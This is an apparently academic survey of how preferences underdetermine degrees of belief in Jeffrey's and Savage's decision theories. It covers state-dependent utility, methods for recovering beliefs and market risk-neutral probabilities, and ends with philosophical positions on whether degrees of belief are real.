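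Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks that rational people should never have unlimited desirabilities, and cites the St Petersburg paradox. The paradox involves a gamble with a ½ chance of a prize worth 2, a ¼ chance of one worth 4, a ⅛ chance of one worth 8, and so on for ever. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Broome answers that Jeffrey's theory doesn't let us attach whatever probabilities we like to prizes. If the applicant thinks that the prize worth 2 has a probability of ¼, the one worth 4 a probability of 1/16, and so on, the prizes add ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the total is only 1.

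Broome's answer shows that unlimited desirabilities can be consistent, but they would be an odd basis for precise beliefs. The remote chances of ruin and triumph narrowed the range of probabilities for an offer from between ⅙ and ⅚ to between 0.495 and 0.505, although they have almost no bearing on whether the employer will choose the applicant. Joyce objects that how strongly someone prefers good things to bad can't determine what they are able to believe. A Buddhist in his example has no desires, like the Zen monk, but can still have beliefs. According to Joyce, Jeffrey credited this point to the philosopher Isaac Levi.

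### Propositions as arrows

Scott Garrabrant suggested a way to draw these transformations, which Abram Demski wrote up in 2018. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin of a graph. The arrow goes P units to the right and P·V units up, or down if P·V is negative. Desirability is the slope of the arrow, and a steeper upward slope means better news. If X and Y are incompatible, the arrow for "X or Y" is the sum of the arrows for X and Y.

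On the even description, the arrow for an offer ends at (½, ½) and the arrow for a rejection ends at (½, −½). They add up to (1, 0), which is the arrow for T. To get the hopeful description, we slide the end of each arrow sideways by half its height, to the right if it is above the horizontal axis and to the left if it is below. The new ends are (¾, ½) and (¼, −½), which still add up to (1, 0). This changes the slopes of both arrows but keeps them in the same order.

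The permitted transformations are those that stretch, slant or rotate the whole graph without reflecting it, as long as every arrow still points to the right and the arrow for T still has a probability of 1. The arrow for a flat rejection is already close to vertical on the hopeful description, and sliding it much further would give it a negative probability. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, some arrows are as close to vertical as we like, both upward and downward, so there is no room to slide at all.

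Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains the same facts without drawing arrows. Averaging alone allows rankings with a more complicated structure. Adding impartiality is equivalent to requiring two dimensions. How much the probabilities can vary then depends on how many directions in this two-dimensional space could serve as the probability axis.

Demski's example shows that judgements about evidence can change too. A traveller must go left or right. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−1/2) and the right path to a pleasant village (1/2). The traveller thinks the two worlds are equally likely, whichever path they take. If we set c to −1/2, the probability of the golden city's world becomes 2/7 if the traveller goes left and 2/3 if they go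 right. The choice of path is now evidence about which world is actual, but going left is still more desirable than going right.

Defenders of the picture conclude that probability and utility are inseparable. Some go further and treat a probability as partly a measure of how much someone cares about a possibility. The formulas that convert between P and P′ both include desirability, so the formula for P′ supports this view less than it seems to. On the hopeful description, the probability of an offer is its old probability plus half of P·V, but we can equally well recover P by subtracting half of P′·V′ from P′. If one of the two functions is pure belief, the other mixes belief with desire, and we can't tell from the applicant's preferences which is which.

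Critics reply that the picture is only a mathematical trick. If we start from only a ranking, they argue, we have no reason to call the horizontal coordinate "probability". They also point out that we can justify the laws of probability by conditions on belief alone. If so, the transformations show a limit on what a ranking of news can reveal, not that belief is a kind of caring. The critics still have to explain what makes one coordinate the applicant's confidence, using something other than her ranking.

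### One belief on two scales, or no definite belief

Zynda credits Levi with the point behind the view that different probability functions in Jeffrey's theory are different scales for measuring one state of belief. On this view, ½ and ¾ describe the same confidence in an offer, just as a Celsius reading and a Fahrenheit reading can describe the same temperature.

The comparison with temperature fails, however, because two objects at the same temperature in Celsius are also at the same temperature in Fahrenheit. An offer, a rejection and heads all have a probability of ½ on the even description, but ¾, ¼ and ½ on the hopeful one. No rule for converting degrees of belief could turn ½ into three different numbers. Maurice's formula, 9p + 1, always gave equal probabilities equal rankings, so there was a much better case for treating his numbers as a new scale.

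A defender can reply that the scale measures belief and desire together. The applicant would then be in a single combined state, which either pair of functions can describe. But this state would not settle whether she is more confident of an offer than of heads. A constructivist can accept that there is no such fact, because nothing in the applicant's preferences depends on it. A realist can say that there may well be a fact that those preferences fail to reveal.

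Her choices between bets do not reveal whether she thinks an offer and a rejection equally likely. Suppose that, on the even description, a prize adds 0.4 to the desirability of either result. A ticket that wins the prize if she gets an offer then has a desirability of ½ × 1.4 + ½ × (−1) = 0.2, and a ticket that wins it if she is rejected has a desirability of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.6) = 0.2. Her indifference between the tickets suggests that she thinks the two results equally likely, but the hopeful description also makes the tickets equally good, at about 0.18 each. On that description, the prize adds only 0.16 to the desirability of an offer but 1.14 to that of a rejection. Which ticket she has is also evidence about the result, since an offer has a probability of 0.77 with the first ticket and 0.68 with the second. Savage's theory would exclude the hopeful description, because the theory requires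 a prize to be worth the same in every state and the probabilities of states to be independent of acts.

A commenter on the online essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls the freedom in Jeffrey's theory a built-in form of imprecision. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two things this could mean. A person's probabilities are *imprecise* if they are exact but we can't measure them exactly. They are *indeterminate* if the person's state of belief itself permits several probability functions. Levi accuses Jeffrey of blurring the distinction.

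Jeffrey's theorem doesn't establish indeterminacy in Levi's sense. Levi discusses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person might permit any probability for black from 0 to ⅔. A bet on red is better than the same bet on black if that probability is below ⅓, and worse if it is above, so the permitted probabilities rank the two bets differently. The applicant's possible probabilities for an offer also cover a wide range, but each is paired with its own desirabilities, and every pair gives the same preferences, so she needn't be undecided about anything.

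The freedom also affects what it means for two people to agree. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if individual and social preferences follow expected-utility theory, and social preferences respect unanimous individual ones, then social utility is a sum of individual utilities. Proofs of this theorem that allow people to have their own probabilities show that everyone must have the same ones. Broome shows that in Jeffrey's theory it is enough that permitted transformations can make everyone's probabilities the same. If the applicant's sister had the hopeful probabilities and desirabilities, she and the applicant would count as agreeing for this purpose, even if one was much more confident of an offer than the other.

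### Adding comparisons of confidence

If preferences leave open how confident the applicant is, we could ask about her confidence directly. Joyce proved in 1999 that this works. His theorem starts with one ranking of propositions by preference and another by confidence. The preferences must satisfy Bolker's conditions, and the confidence ranking must satisfy de Finetti's requirements and a continuity condition. The two rankings must also fit together. For example, if "offer or rejection by letter" is worse news than "offer or rejection by phone", although rejection by letter is no worse than rejection by phone, the applicant must be more confident of rejection by letter. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) restates the result that, under these conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and desirability is fixed apart from its zero point and unit.

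The theorem uses a complete ranking by confidence, but the applicant's preferences already determine so much that a single comparison can supply the rest. Suppose we start from the even description and learn that the true probability of an offer is some number q. A formula in Joyce's proof then gives

c = (q − P(offer)) / (P(offer)V(offer)) = (q − ½)/½.

If she is as confident of an offer as of heads, q is ½ and c is 0, so the even description is correct. If she is as confident of an offer as of at least one head in two tosses, q is ¾ and c is ½, so the hopeful description is correct. Because she doesn't care about the tosses, their probabilities are the same on every description, so they can serve as a standard.

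Adopting this remedy means giving up the aim of deriving all of belief from preference, which Joyce welcomes. He points out that when desirabilities are limited, someone can have preferences that satisfy all of Bolker's conditions and still have beliefs that break the laws of probability. The applicant could be more confident of an offer than of heads, and also more confident of a rejection than of tails. No probability function allows this, but her preferences leave both comparisons open, so they don't rule it out. Joyce concludes that the laws of probability must be separate requirements on belief.

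One could avoid his conclusion by insisting that a rational person has only the beliefs that follow from their preferences. The applicant would then have no view about whether an offer is more likely than heads. She could acquire one if she began to care more about remote extremes, but Joyce's Buddhist example makes this consequence hard to accept. The general case for treating comparative confidence as basic doesn't depend on Jeffrey's theory, but the theory shows that such comparisons may need to add little to preferences.

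### Adding conditionals and other acts

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, keeps to preferences but adds new things to prefer. His theory covers conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip will be cancelled". With the desirability of T at 0, it values a conditional by the formula

V(if X then Y) = P(X)·(V(X and Y) − V(X)).

The difference in brackets is how much better X becomes when Y comes with it, and P(X) is the chance that this will matter.

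Unlike Jeffrey's propositions, such conditionals can tell the applicant's two descriptions apart:

| Conditional | Even description | Hopeful description |
|---|---|---|
| If there is an offer, it is for the permanent job | ½ × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25 | ¾ × (0.86 − 0.67) = 0.14 |
| If there is a rejection, she may reapply | ½ × (−0.5 + 1) = 0.25 | ¼ × (−0.67 + 2) = 0.33 |

If she is indifferent between the two conditionals, the even description fits and the hopeful description doesn't. If she prefers the conditional about reapplying, the even description is wrong.

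The conditionals add information only because they aren't ordinary propositions. The conditional about the permanent job differs from the proposition "either there is no offer or she gets the permanent job". Learning that proposition would rule out the temporary job and so reduce the probability of an offer from ½ to ⅓. The proposition's desirability on the even description is about −0.17, so it is bad news, whereas the conditional is good news. Bradley also requires someone's confidence in "if X then Y" to equal the probability of Y given X. The philosopher David Lewis and others showed that this can't hold if conditionals obey the ordinary logic of propositions, so Bradley gives them a different logic.

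Bradley proves that suitable preferences over conditional prospects determine a unique probability function. However, some of his assumptions are demanding. One is that for any two prospects, we can add a condition to one that makes it exactly as desirable as the other. Joyce rejects a similar assumption in another theory, asking what could make us indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) praises Bolker's theorem for not needing such "mitigators". Bradley admits that his assumption is strong but considers it a technical convenience that doesn't distort the result.

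Bradley's proof also assumes that for any two prospects there is a third whose desirability is their sum, and that every prospect has an opposite. Repeated addition then produces desirabilities without upper or lower limit, which would fix the probabilities in Jeffrey's theory even without conditionals. Bradley says he could restrict the assumption to prospects within certain bounds, though the mathematics would be harder. The applicant's desirabilities all lie between −1.5 and 1.5, so her case shows more clearly that conditionals themselves can help fix the probabilities. But it may be hard to find out which conditional she prefers because, as Bradley accepts, choices reflect such preferences only indirectly.

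Samet and Schmeidler restore uniqueness by bringing back Savage's acts. They start with a person who has chosen an act, such as submitting a paper to a particular journal, and who ranks events by how welcome news of them would be given that act. This ranking alone leaves probability and desirability as undetermined as they are in Jeffrey's theory. Samet and Schmeidler therefore also consider how the person would rank events under many other acts, and require the rankings to be consistent with one another. For any two events that aren't too large, some act gives the same consequence in both. The events are then equally desirable under that act, so the test behind impartiality can compare their probabilities. These acts can include the impossible gambles that Jeffrey's theory was meant to avoid.

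## When the value of a consequence depends on the state

Savage's theorem yields one probability for each event only because it treats each consequence as worth the same in every state. If a prize's value varies with the state, it can mislead us about a person's beliefs, as with the football supporter who enjoys champagne more after a win. Prizes worth the same in every state would avoid this error, but we can't identify them from a person's ranking of acts, however many acts they rank. Unless we know which prizes these are, the ranking is compatible with almost any probabilities.

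### Aumann's letter

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) illustrates the problem with a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. He loves her, and money would mean much less to him if she died. He might therefore rather win $100 if she survives than win $100 if a coin lands heads, even though he thinks her chances are no better than even.

Suppose a husband in this position is indifferent between winning $100 if his wife dies and winning $100 if she lives. His preferences among all other bets also fit the expected-utility rule, with a probability of ½ each for her death and her survival and a value of 1 for each dollar. Savage's method implies that he thinks she is equally likely to live or die. But he would have the same preferences if he put the probability of her death at 0.8 and valued money four times as much if she lives as if she dies.

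| Bet | Death 0.5, a dollar always worth 1 | Death 0.8, a dollar worth 0.625 if she dies and 2.5 if she lives |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if she dies | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.8 × 62.5 = 50 |
| $100 if she lives | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.2 × 250 = 50 |
| $60 if she dies, $20 if she lives | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 | 0.8 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 40 |

To see why this always works, let p be the original probability function and q any other that is positive wherever p is. For every state s and consequence x,

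p(s)·u(x) = q(s)·[p(s)/q(s)]·u(x).

If we replace p with q and multiply utility in each state by p(s)/q(s), the expected utility of every act stays the same. Here p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.8, 0.2), so the multipliers are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The same preferences would also fit a probability of death of 0.01 or 0.99. In Jeffrey's theory, by contrast, the job applicant's probability of an offer had to stay between ⅙ and ⅚.

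We can also add any constant to all the utilities in one state. This changes the value of every act by the same amount, so we can't even infer from the husband's bets that he wants his wife to live. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves similar results for decisions whose value can depend on what would have happened otherwise. If people compare decisions only within each state, their preferences determine the product of probability and utility but not either factor on its own.

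### What Savage's axioms rule out

Two of Savage's axioms seem to require that consequences have the same value in every state. One is the dominance condition that the walker with the umbrella violated, and the other is the axiom that the choice of prize mustn't affect which event a person bets on. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) tests both axioms on four versions of the husband. In all four, x dollars are worth x if the wife lives.

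A *cautious* husband thinks his wife is as likely to die as to live, but he would be more averse to risk if she died. To him, x dollars are worth x if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the other bet. If the prize is $9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers to bet on her death. The prize affects which event he bets on, so he violates the axiom about the choice of prize.

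An *ascetic* husband would turn against worldly goods if his wife died, so that x dollars would then be worth −x to him. He puts her chance of survival at ⅔. He prefers $100 for sure to nothing, because ⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 100 is positive, but he prefers nothing to a bet that pays $100 only if she dies. These preferences violate the dominance condition. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he thinks her death less likely than an impossible event, although he gives it a probability of ⅓.

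The other two husbands satisfy all the axioms. A *devastated* husband would not care about money if his wife died. A bet on her death is therefore worth nothing to him, so Savage's method gives her death a probability of 0, even though he thinks she is as likely to die as to live. A *downhearted* husband also thinks her chances of survival are even, but he would enjoy every dollar half as much without her. A bet that pays $100 if she survives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and one that pays $100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. Savage's method therefore gives her survival a probability of ⅔ and her death a probability of ⅓.

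The axioms don't rule out the downhearted husband because they constrain only the shape of the desire function in each state. If $50 lies midway between nothing and $100 in one state, it must lie midway in the other states too. But the distance from nothing to $100 can be larger in one state than in another, and no axiom constrains these distances separately from the probabilities that multiply them. When the axioms hold, a representation with the same values in every state always exists, but the axioms don't make it the correct one. Baccelli points out that if we allow all the alternative representations, all we can safely conclude about a person's beliefs is that they give an event positive probability if they care what they get when it happens.

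Ramsey's method has the same weakness. It starts from an ethically neutral event that the person believes to degree one half. The method identifies this event by the person's indifference between two gambles, but that indifference can't show that the event is neutral.

### Savage's reply

Savage answered that Aumann had described the consequences incompletely. The husband gets either $100 with his wife alive or $100 with his wife dead. Once a consequence includes everything he cares about, its value no longer depends on the state.

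Savage's theorem, however, requires each consequence to be available in every state. The husband must therefore rank an act that gives him $100 and a living wife even if the operation kills her. Savage was prepared to accept this, and could imagine that she died medically and yet returned to her husband in good health. He also admitted that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2022, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*).

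The difficulty affects Savage's own examples. Gaifman and Liu (2015) observe in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that it would take a miracle to make a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. They prove that problems with finitely many acts, events and consequences need only two consequences that are available in every state. We can then value every other act by comparing it with bets between those two. This avoids most of the impossible pairings of states and consequences, but the difference in value between the two consequences must still be the same in every state. If money is one of them, we still can't determine the husband's beliefs from his bets.

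Baccelli objects that Savage's reply also makes it impossible by definition for value to depend on the state. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that what money is worth to people depends on their health, which seems to be a claim that could be true or false. The reply also creates a problem for inferring beliefs from choices. The husband can choose between sums of money, but nobody can offer him his wife's survival in a state where she dies. If we remove the impossible acts, no two states have a consequence in common, and we can again change the probabilities as we like by rescaling the values in each state. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) likewise warn in *States and Contingencies* that preferences can become unobservable if states are specified so fully that they settle everything.

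### Betting in dollars and betting in yen

The problem can arise without strong feelings about the states like the husband's. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld give an example about exchange rates. Tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. A trader is indifferent between three bets, each paying $1 at a different rate and nothing at the other two. If a dollar is worth the same to the trader at every rate, the trader must give each rate a probability of ⅓.

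We can also describe the three bets as paying 100 yen at the first rate, 125 yen at the second and 150 yen at the third. If a yen is worth the same at every rate, the trader's indifference implies that

100·p₁ = 125·p₂ = 150·p₃.

Since the probabilities add to 1, they must be about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. A dollar and a yen can't both keep a constant value while the exchange rate between them changes. On the first description, a yen is worth most to the trader when a dollar buys the fewest yen, while on the second, a dollar is worth most when it buys the most yen. Still, both descriptions fit all the trader's bets in either currency and satisfy Savage's axioms.

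Goods, like money, can be worth more in some states than in others, as umbrellas are in the rain. The problem therefore remains if we assume that neither currency matters for its own sake and measure prizes by what the trader can buy with them. Measuring prizes this way would still help if the prices of goods in one currency stayed fixed.

Anyone who only wants to predict the trader's bets can use either description, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know what another person believes. If Mrs Smith, as Baccelli calls the patient, had a husband who was a surgeon, she might want his opinion before agreeing to the operation. Tsakas's example is an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices. The investor doesn't care whether the expert is going to buy a house, so numbers that only predict the expert's own choices are of no use.

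### Preferences under imagined chances

We can get further evidence by asking the husband about situations in which we state the chances ourselves. Suppose he really does put the probability of his wife's death at 0.8 and value money four times as much if she lives. If we ask him to imagine that her chances are even, he will be indifferent between $100 if she dies and $25 if she lives. This shows that a dollar is worth four times as much to him if she lives. Since he values actual bets of $100 on her death and on her survival equally, he must think she is four times as likely to die as to live, so his probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

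Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind used preferences of this kind in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983). The calculation assumes that the factor of four is the same under the chances he imagines as under those he believes in. Comparisons under a single set of stated chances can't test this, and Baccelli reports a proof that they don't determine beliefs uniquely. A theorem by Karni and Schmeidler therefore also uses comparisons between different stated chances. For example, the husband might have to rank a 70 per cent chance of his wife's survival with no money against a 60 per cent chance with $100. The theorem also requires his preferences within each state to match those in his actual bets.

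The theorem identifies the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It can't completely identify the devastated husband's beliefs, because no payment matters to him if his wife dies. But it can show that he ignores bets on her death for this reason, rather than because he is certain she will live.

The drawback is that many of these preferences can't correspond to any choice. Someone choosing an act has one set of beliefs, whereas the husband has to compare getting one prize while believing one thing with getting another prize while believing something else. Baccelli concluded in 2015 that every complete solution has to go beyond choices in some way like this. Economists who accept only choices as evidence may reject such a solution. It is less of a problem for someone who regards preference as a state of mind, although it is still doubtful how reliably people can report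 such preferences.

### Acts that alter the chances

In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze found a different source of evidence in people's influence over some of the events they bet on. This influence can reveal what consequences are worth to them in different states, though it usually makes belief harder to measure. For example, an archer who will win $100 for missing the target has a reason to miss it.

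Suppose a gardener bets on whether a seedling will survive. She can raise its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.6 by watering it, which costs her nothing. She waters it if she has bet on its survival, but not if she has bet on its death. An observer wonders whether a prize might be worth 0.625 times as much to her if the seedling survives and 2.5 times as much if it dies. To keep the value of each bet the same, we have to divide her probabilities by these multipliers:

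- Without water, 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.8 and 0.2.
- With water, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.96 and 0.16.

The second pair adds to 1.12, so these numbers aren't probabilities. Any other multipliers, m for survival and n for death, must satisfy both

0.5/m + 0.5/n = 1 and 0.6/m + 0.4/n = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that m and n are equal, so both must be 1. With more than two states, the person needs at least as many independent ways to influence the chances as there are states.

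An observer can get evidence of the gardener's influence without watching her. The gardener would rather learn which bet she has while she can still water the seedling, and someone with no influence would have no such reason to care when they found out. But this argument assumes that exerting influence takes no effort, or always the same effort. It also doesn't help with the husband, who can't affect the operation, or with an economist who bets on next year's growth.

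Many theorists concluded that choices can reveal beliefs only about events that the person can influence. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, rejects this conclusion. The two equations above require only that the probabilities used to evaluate an act vary from one act to another, which also happens without influence under several rules other than expected utility.

One such rule is for people who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and who judge each act by the probability in that range that makes it look worst. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.7. They use 0.4 as the probability of rain when evaluating a bet on rain, and 0.7 when evaluating a bet on dry weather. A pair of multipliers, one for rain and one for dry weather, would have to turn both (0.4, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3) into probabilities that sum to 1, and again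 only 1 and 1 do this. The person's bets can therefore determine the range, even though the person has no influence on the weather. If they followed the expected-utility rule, their bets could not determine their probability of rain.

This result, like Drèze's method, allows the value of a consequence to depend on the state, but only if it does so in the same way for every act. Baccelli admits that this condition is comparable to Savage's assumption, though weaker. In *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021), he discusses how dropping it adds infinitely many representations, even for preferences that fit expected utility. He also concedes that a range inferred from choices may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as belief. The person who uses 0.4 and 0.7 might be fairly confident of a number in between and simply be cautious. The reappraisal shows that decision rules are not all equally affected,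 but it doesn't help with Savage's own rule.

Recent models of choice also obtain definite beliefs by restricting how desire can vary. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), the value of a loss depends on the gain that comes with it. This restriction rules out the free multipliers that would leave beliefs indefinite, but the uniqueness result holds only among desire functions with that structure. In *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026), the weights on states can depend on the desire functions themselves. Savage's theory then applies only if we replace these weights with a probability function from outside the model.

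### Choices before and after news

If a person revises their beliefs by the laws of probability, their average confidence after some news must equal their confidence beforehand. In *Bayesian Identification*, Jay Lu (2019) uses this to separate belief from desire by observing how often people make each choice with less information and with more.

For example, suppose the husband still thinks that his wife has a 0.8 probability of dying and values money four times as much if she lives. Before the operation she has a scan, and half of all such scans are bad. A bad scan would raise his probability of her death to 0.96, and a good one would lower it to 0.64. These average to 0.8, which matches his probability before the scan.

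An observer who assumes that money has a constant value gets different numbers. After a bad scan, the husband values a dollar paid if his wife dies at 0.96 × 0.625 = 0.6 and a dollar paid if she lives at 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.1, so the observer infers a probability of 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 that she will die. After a good scan, the values are 0.4 and 0.9, and the observer infers 0.31. These two probabilities average 0.58, but they should average 0.5, the probability the observer inferred before the scan. The mismatch shows that money doesn't have a constant value. It disappears only if the observer assumes that a dollar is worth four times as much to the husband if his wife lives as it is if she dies.

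The observer needs to know that half the scans are bad, and to assume that the husband knows it too. The husband's bets on the scan would hide the mismatch. He values a dollar after a bad scan at 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.35 and a dollar after a good one at 0.65, so he bets as if a bad scan had a probability of 0.35. With those weights, 0.86 and 0.31 average to 0.5 and no mismatch appears. News therefore adds evidence only if we can learn how likely it was from something other than bets, and if the husband revises his beliefs correctly.

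Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making with Action-Dependent Subjective Probabilities* (2011) combines news with influence. In this theory, people rank plans that specify an action and a bet for each piece of news they might receive. Suppose a bet pays the gardener just enough extra if the seedling dies to make up for losing it. She then has no reason to water it. Bets like this can show which payments are equally good in different states, provided she can affect the result and the news itself doesn't change what the payments are worth to her.

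Tsakas needs neither influence nor repeated observations. In his version of Aumann's story, a man is paralysed and his wife privately thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. He is in a trial in which he is equally likely to receive a drug or a placebo, and she doesn't know which he received. Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance to 30 per cent. We offer her bets on whether he received the placebo, some that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he doesn't. Money may be worth more to her if he recovers, but once we fix whether he recovers, it should be worth the same whichever treatment he had.

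Her bets show that the probability that he received the placebo is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = ¼ if he recovers and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 9/16 if he doesn't. Let r be her overall probability that he recovers. We know that the placebo has a probability of ½, so

½ = ¼·r + 9/16·(1 − r),

and r is 0.2. The probability that he both received the placebo and recovers is therefore ¼ × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by ½ gives 0.1, her original confidence in his recovery.

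This method still relies on the assumption that once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he received. That might be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She must also accept the stated chance of a placebo and think that the drug makes some difference. But these assumptions are easier to defend than Savage's, because we can choose the additional event after finding out what she cares about. If there is no suitable trial, Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50 per cent chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. Whether the doctor is a charlatan should make no difference to what money is worth to her.

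### Asking about belief directly

The simplest method is to ask the husband how likely he thinks his wife is to die. If he says 80 per cent, and we believe him, we can infer from his bets that money is worth four times as much to him if she lives. This assumes that he is honest, knows his own degree of confidence and is using the number as a probability in the theory's sense. A husband who can't bear to say what he expects may give a more hopeful answer.

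Paying him for accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Suppose we ask for a probability r of her death and pay him $100(1 − (1 − r)²) if she dies and $100(1 − r²) if she lives. If a dollar were worth the same to him in both cases, he would do best to report his actual probability, 80 per cent. But he weights a dollar by 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 if she dies and by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 if she lives, so his best report is 50 per cent. His answer, like a bet, depends on how much he values money in each case as well as on his probability. Not paying him avoids this distortion but gives him no financial reason to answer carefully.

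### What market prices reveal

Economists face the same problem when they try to infer investors' beliefs from prices. Suppose one contract costs $0.30 today and pays $1 next year if there is a recession, while another costs $0.70 and pays $1 if there is a boom. Ignoring interest, each price is the probability of the state multiplied by the marginal value of money in it, which is how much an extra dollar is worth there compared with a dollar now. Investors would produce these prices if they put the probability of a recession at 0.3 and valued an extra dollar equally in both states. They would also produce them if they put the probability at 0.2 and valued an extra dollar at 1.5 in a recession and 0.875 in a boom, since 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

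Economists call the figures 0.3 and 0.7 *risk-neutral probabilities*. They are what investors' probabilities would be if money had the same marginal value in every state. They are useful for pricing other contracts, because a contract that pays $10 in a recession and $20 in a boom must cost 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = $17 whichever description is correct. But they aren't a reliable guide to how likely investors think a recession is, because people usually have less money in a recession and an extra dollar is worth more to them then.

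Stephen Ross argued in *The Recovery Theorem* (2015) that prices can reveal the two factors separately if we know what they would be from each starting state. Suppose contracts that pay $1 next year have these prices:

| Economy this year | Pays in a recession | Pays in a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | $0.54 | $0.24 |
| Boom | $0.27 | $0.72 |

Ross assumes that what an extra dollar is worth depends only on the current state of the economy, apart from a constant discount d for waiting a year. Let h be how many times as much a dollar is worth in a recession as in a boom. In a recession, the price of a contract that pays in a boom is d times the probability of a boom, divided by h. We therefore multiply $0.24 by h to remove the difference in value, and for the same reason divide $0.27 by h. The probabilities from each starting state must add to 1, so

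0.54 + 0.24h = d and 0.27/h + 0.72 = d.

The only positive solution is h = 1.5 and d = 0.9. The probability that a recession continues is then 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, and the probability that one follows a boom is 0.27/(1.5 × 0.9) = 0.2. Dividing each price by the total for its row gives the risk-neutral probabilities, which are higher, at about 0.69 and 0.27. Ross's general proof uses a theorem about matrices of positive numbers, which guarantees only one positive solution for any finite number of states. In practice, nobody in a recession can observe the prices that would hold in a boom, so Ross has to infer them from contracts that pay at different future dates.

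The argument resembles Drèze's. The two starting states have different probabilities associated with them, as watering and not watering the seedling did, and the same multipliers have to fit both. The argument also requires a similar restriction, that the value of money doesn't depend on how the economy reached its current state.

Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman challenge this restriction in *Misspecified Recovery* (2016). In many standard models, some shocks permanently affect how much people can consume, so money can have different values in two booms with different histories. Suppose the true probability that a recession continues is 0.5, and that these long-run effects multiply the value of a dollar by a further 1.2 if it continues and by 0.8 if a boom follows. Since 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the prices in the first row are the same as before, and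 Ross's method still gives a probability of 0.6. The method counts part of investors' concern about long-run risk as belief. Records of how often recessions continue could reveal the error, but only if investors' beliefs match those frequencies, as the husband's had to match the frequency of bad scans.

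## When two representations describe the same state of mind

Leonard, Maurice and Nora would all make the same choices, although the numbers for their beliefs differ. The same is true of two husbands, one who thinks his wife is as likely to die as to live, and one who puts the probability of her death at 0.8 but values money more if she lives. In each case we may be comparing different states of mind or describing one state in different ways. We can't settle which from the formulas, because the answer depends on what belief and desire are.

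### Zynda's four positions

Zynda distinguishes four views about whether degrees of belief are real. *Eliminativism* is the view that nobody has them and that a good account of the mind would not mention them. The best argument for it is that simpler things may explain what people do. If a cook always breaks the last egg into a saucer because her mother taught her to, we don't need a degree of belief of 0.9 to explain her choice. But habits explain less when people face new choices or change their minds in response to evidence, and it is hard to describe such cases without saying how confident people are.

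*Antirealism* also denies that degrees of belief are psychological states, but keeps them as a useful way to describe preferences. This explains why nothing seems to favour Leonard's numbers over Maurice's, since on this view both only describe preferences, and the preferences are the same. But belief seems to affect more than preference. Meacham and Weisberg, following Christensen, point out that beliefs also cause fear and anger, which can interfere with what we do. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Someone who looked only at this preference could easily get their belief wrong.

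*Weak realism* holds that people have degrees of belief, but that only their order is real. *Strong realism* holds that one of the rival numerical descriptions is the true one. The best argument for going beyond order is that the size of a difference in confidence can matter. Meacham and Weisberg suggest that if you are almost equally confident in two events, habit may decide which you bet on, whereas a larger difference would override the habit. They also mention a standard account of evidence, on which seeing something that is neither black nor a raven should make you more confident that all ravens are black, but only very slightly. They don't think we can accept that the order is real while treating such magnitudes as a convenient fiction, because we have the same reasons to believe in both.

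These examples support the idea that belief has magnitudes, but not any particular numbers for them. The increase in confidence about ravens would be just as slight on a scale from 0 to 100. So one could hold that belief has more than an order, even though no single set of numbers is the correct one.

### Interpreting a person as a whole

*Interpretivists* hold that people have whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of them overall. For Maher, an interpretation has to make sense of a person's preferences. Attributing certain probabilities and utilities to someone is correct if it belongs to an interpretation that makes good enough sense of all their preferences, and better sense than any rival. If the preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, an interpretation with probabilities fits them perfectly.

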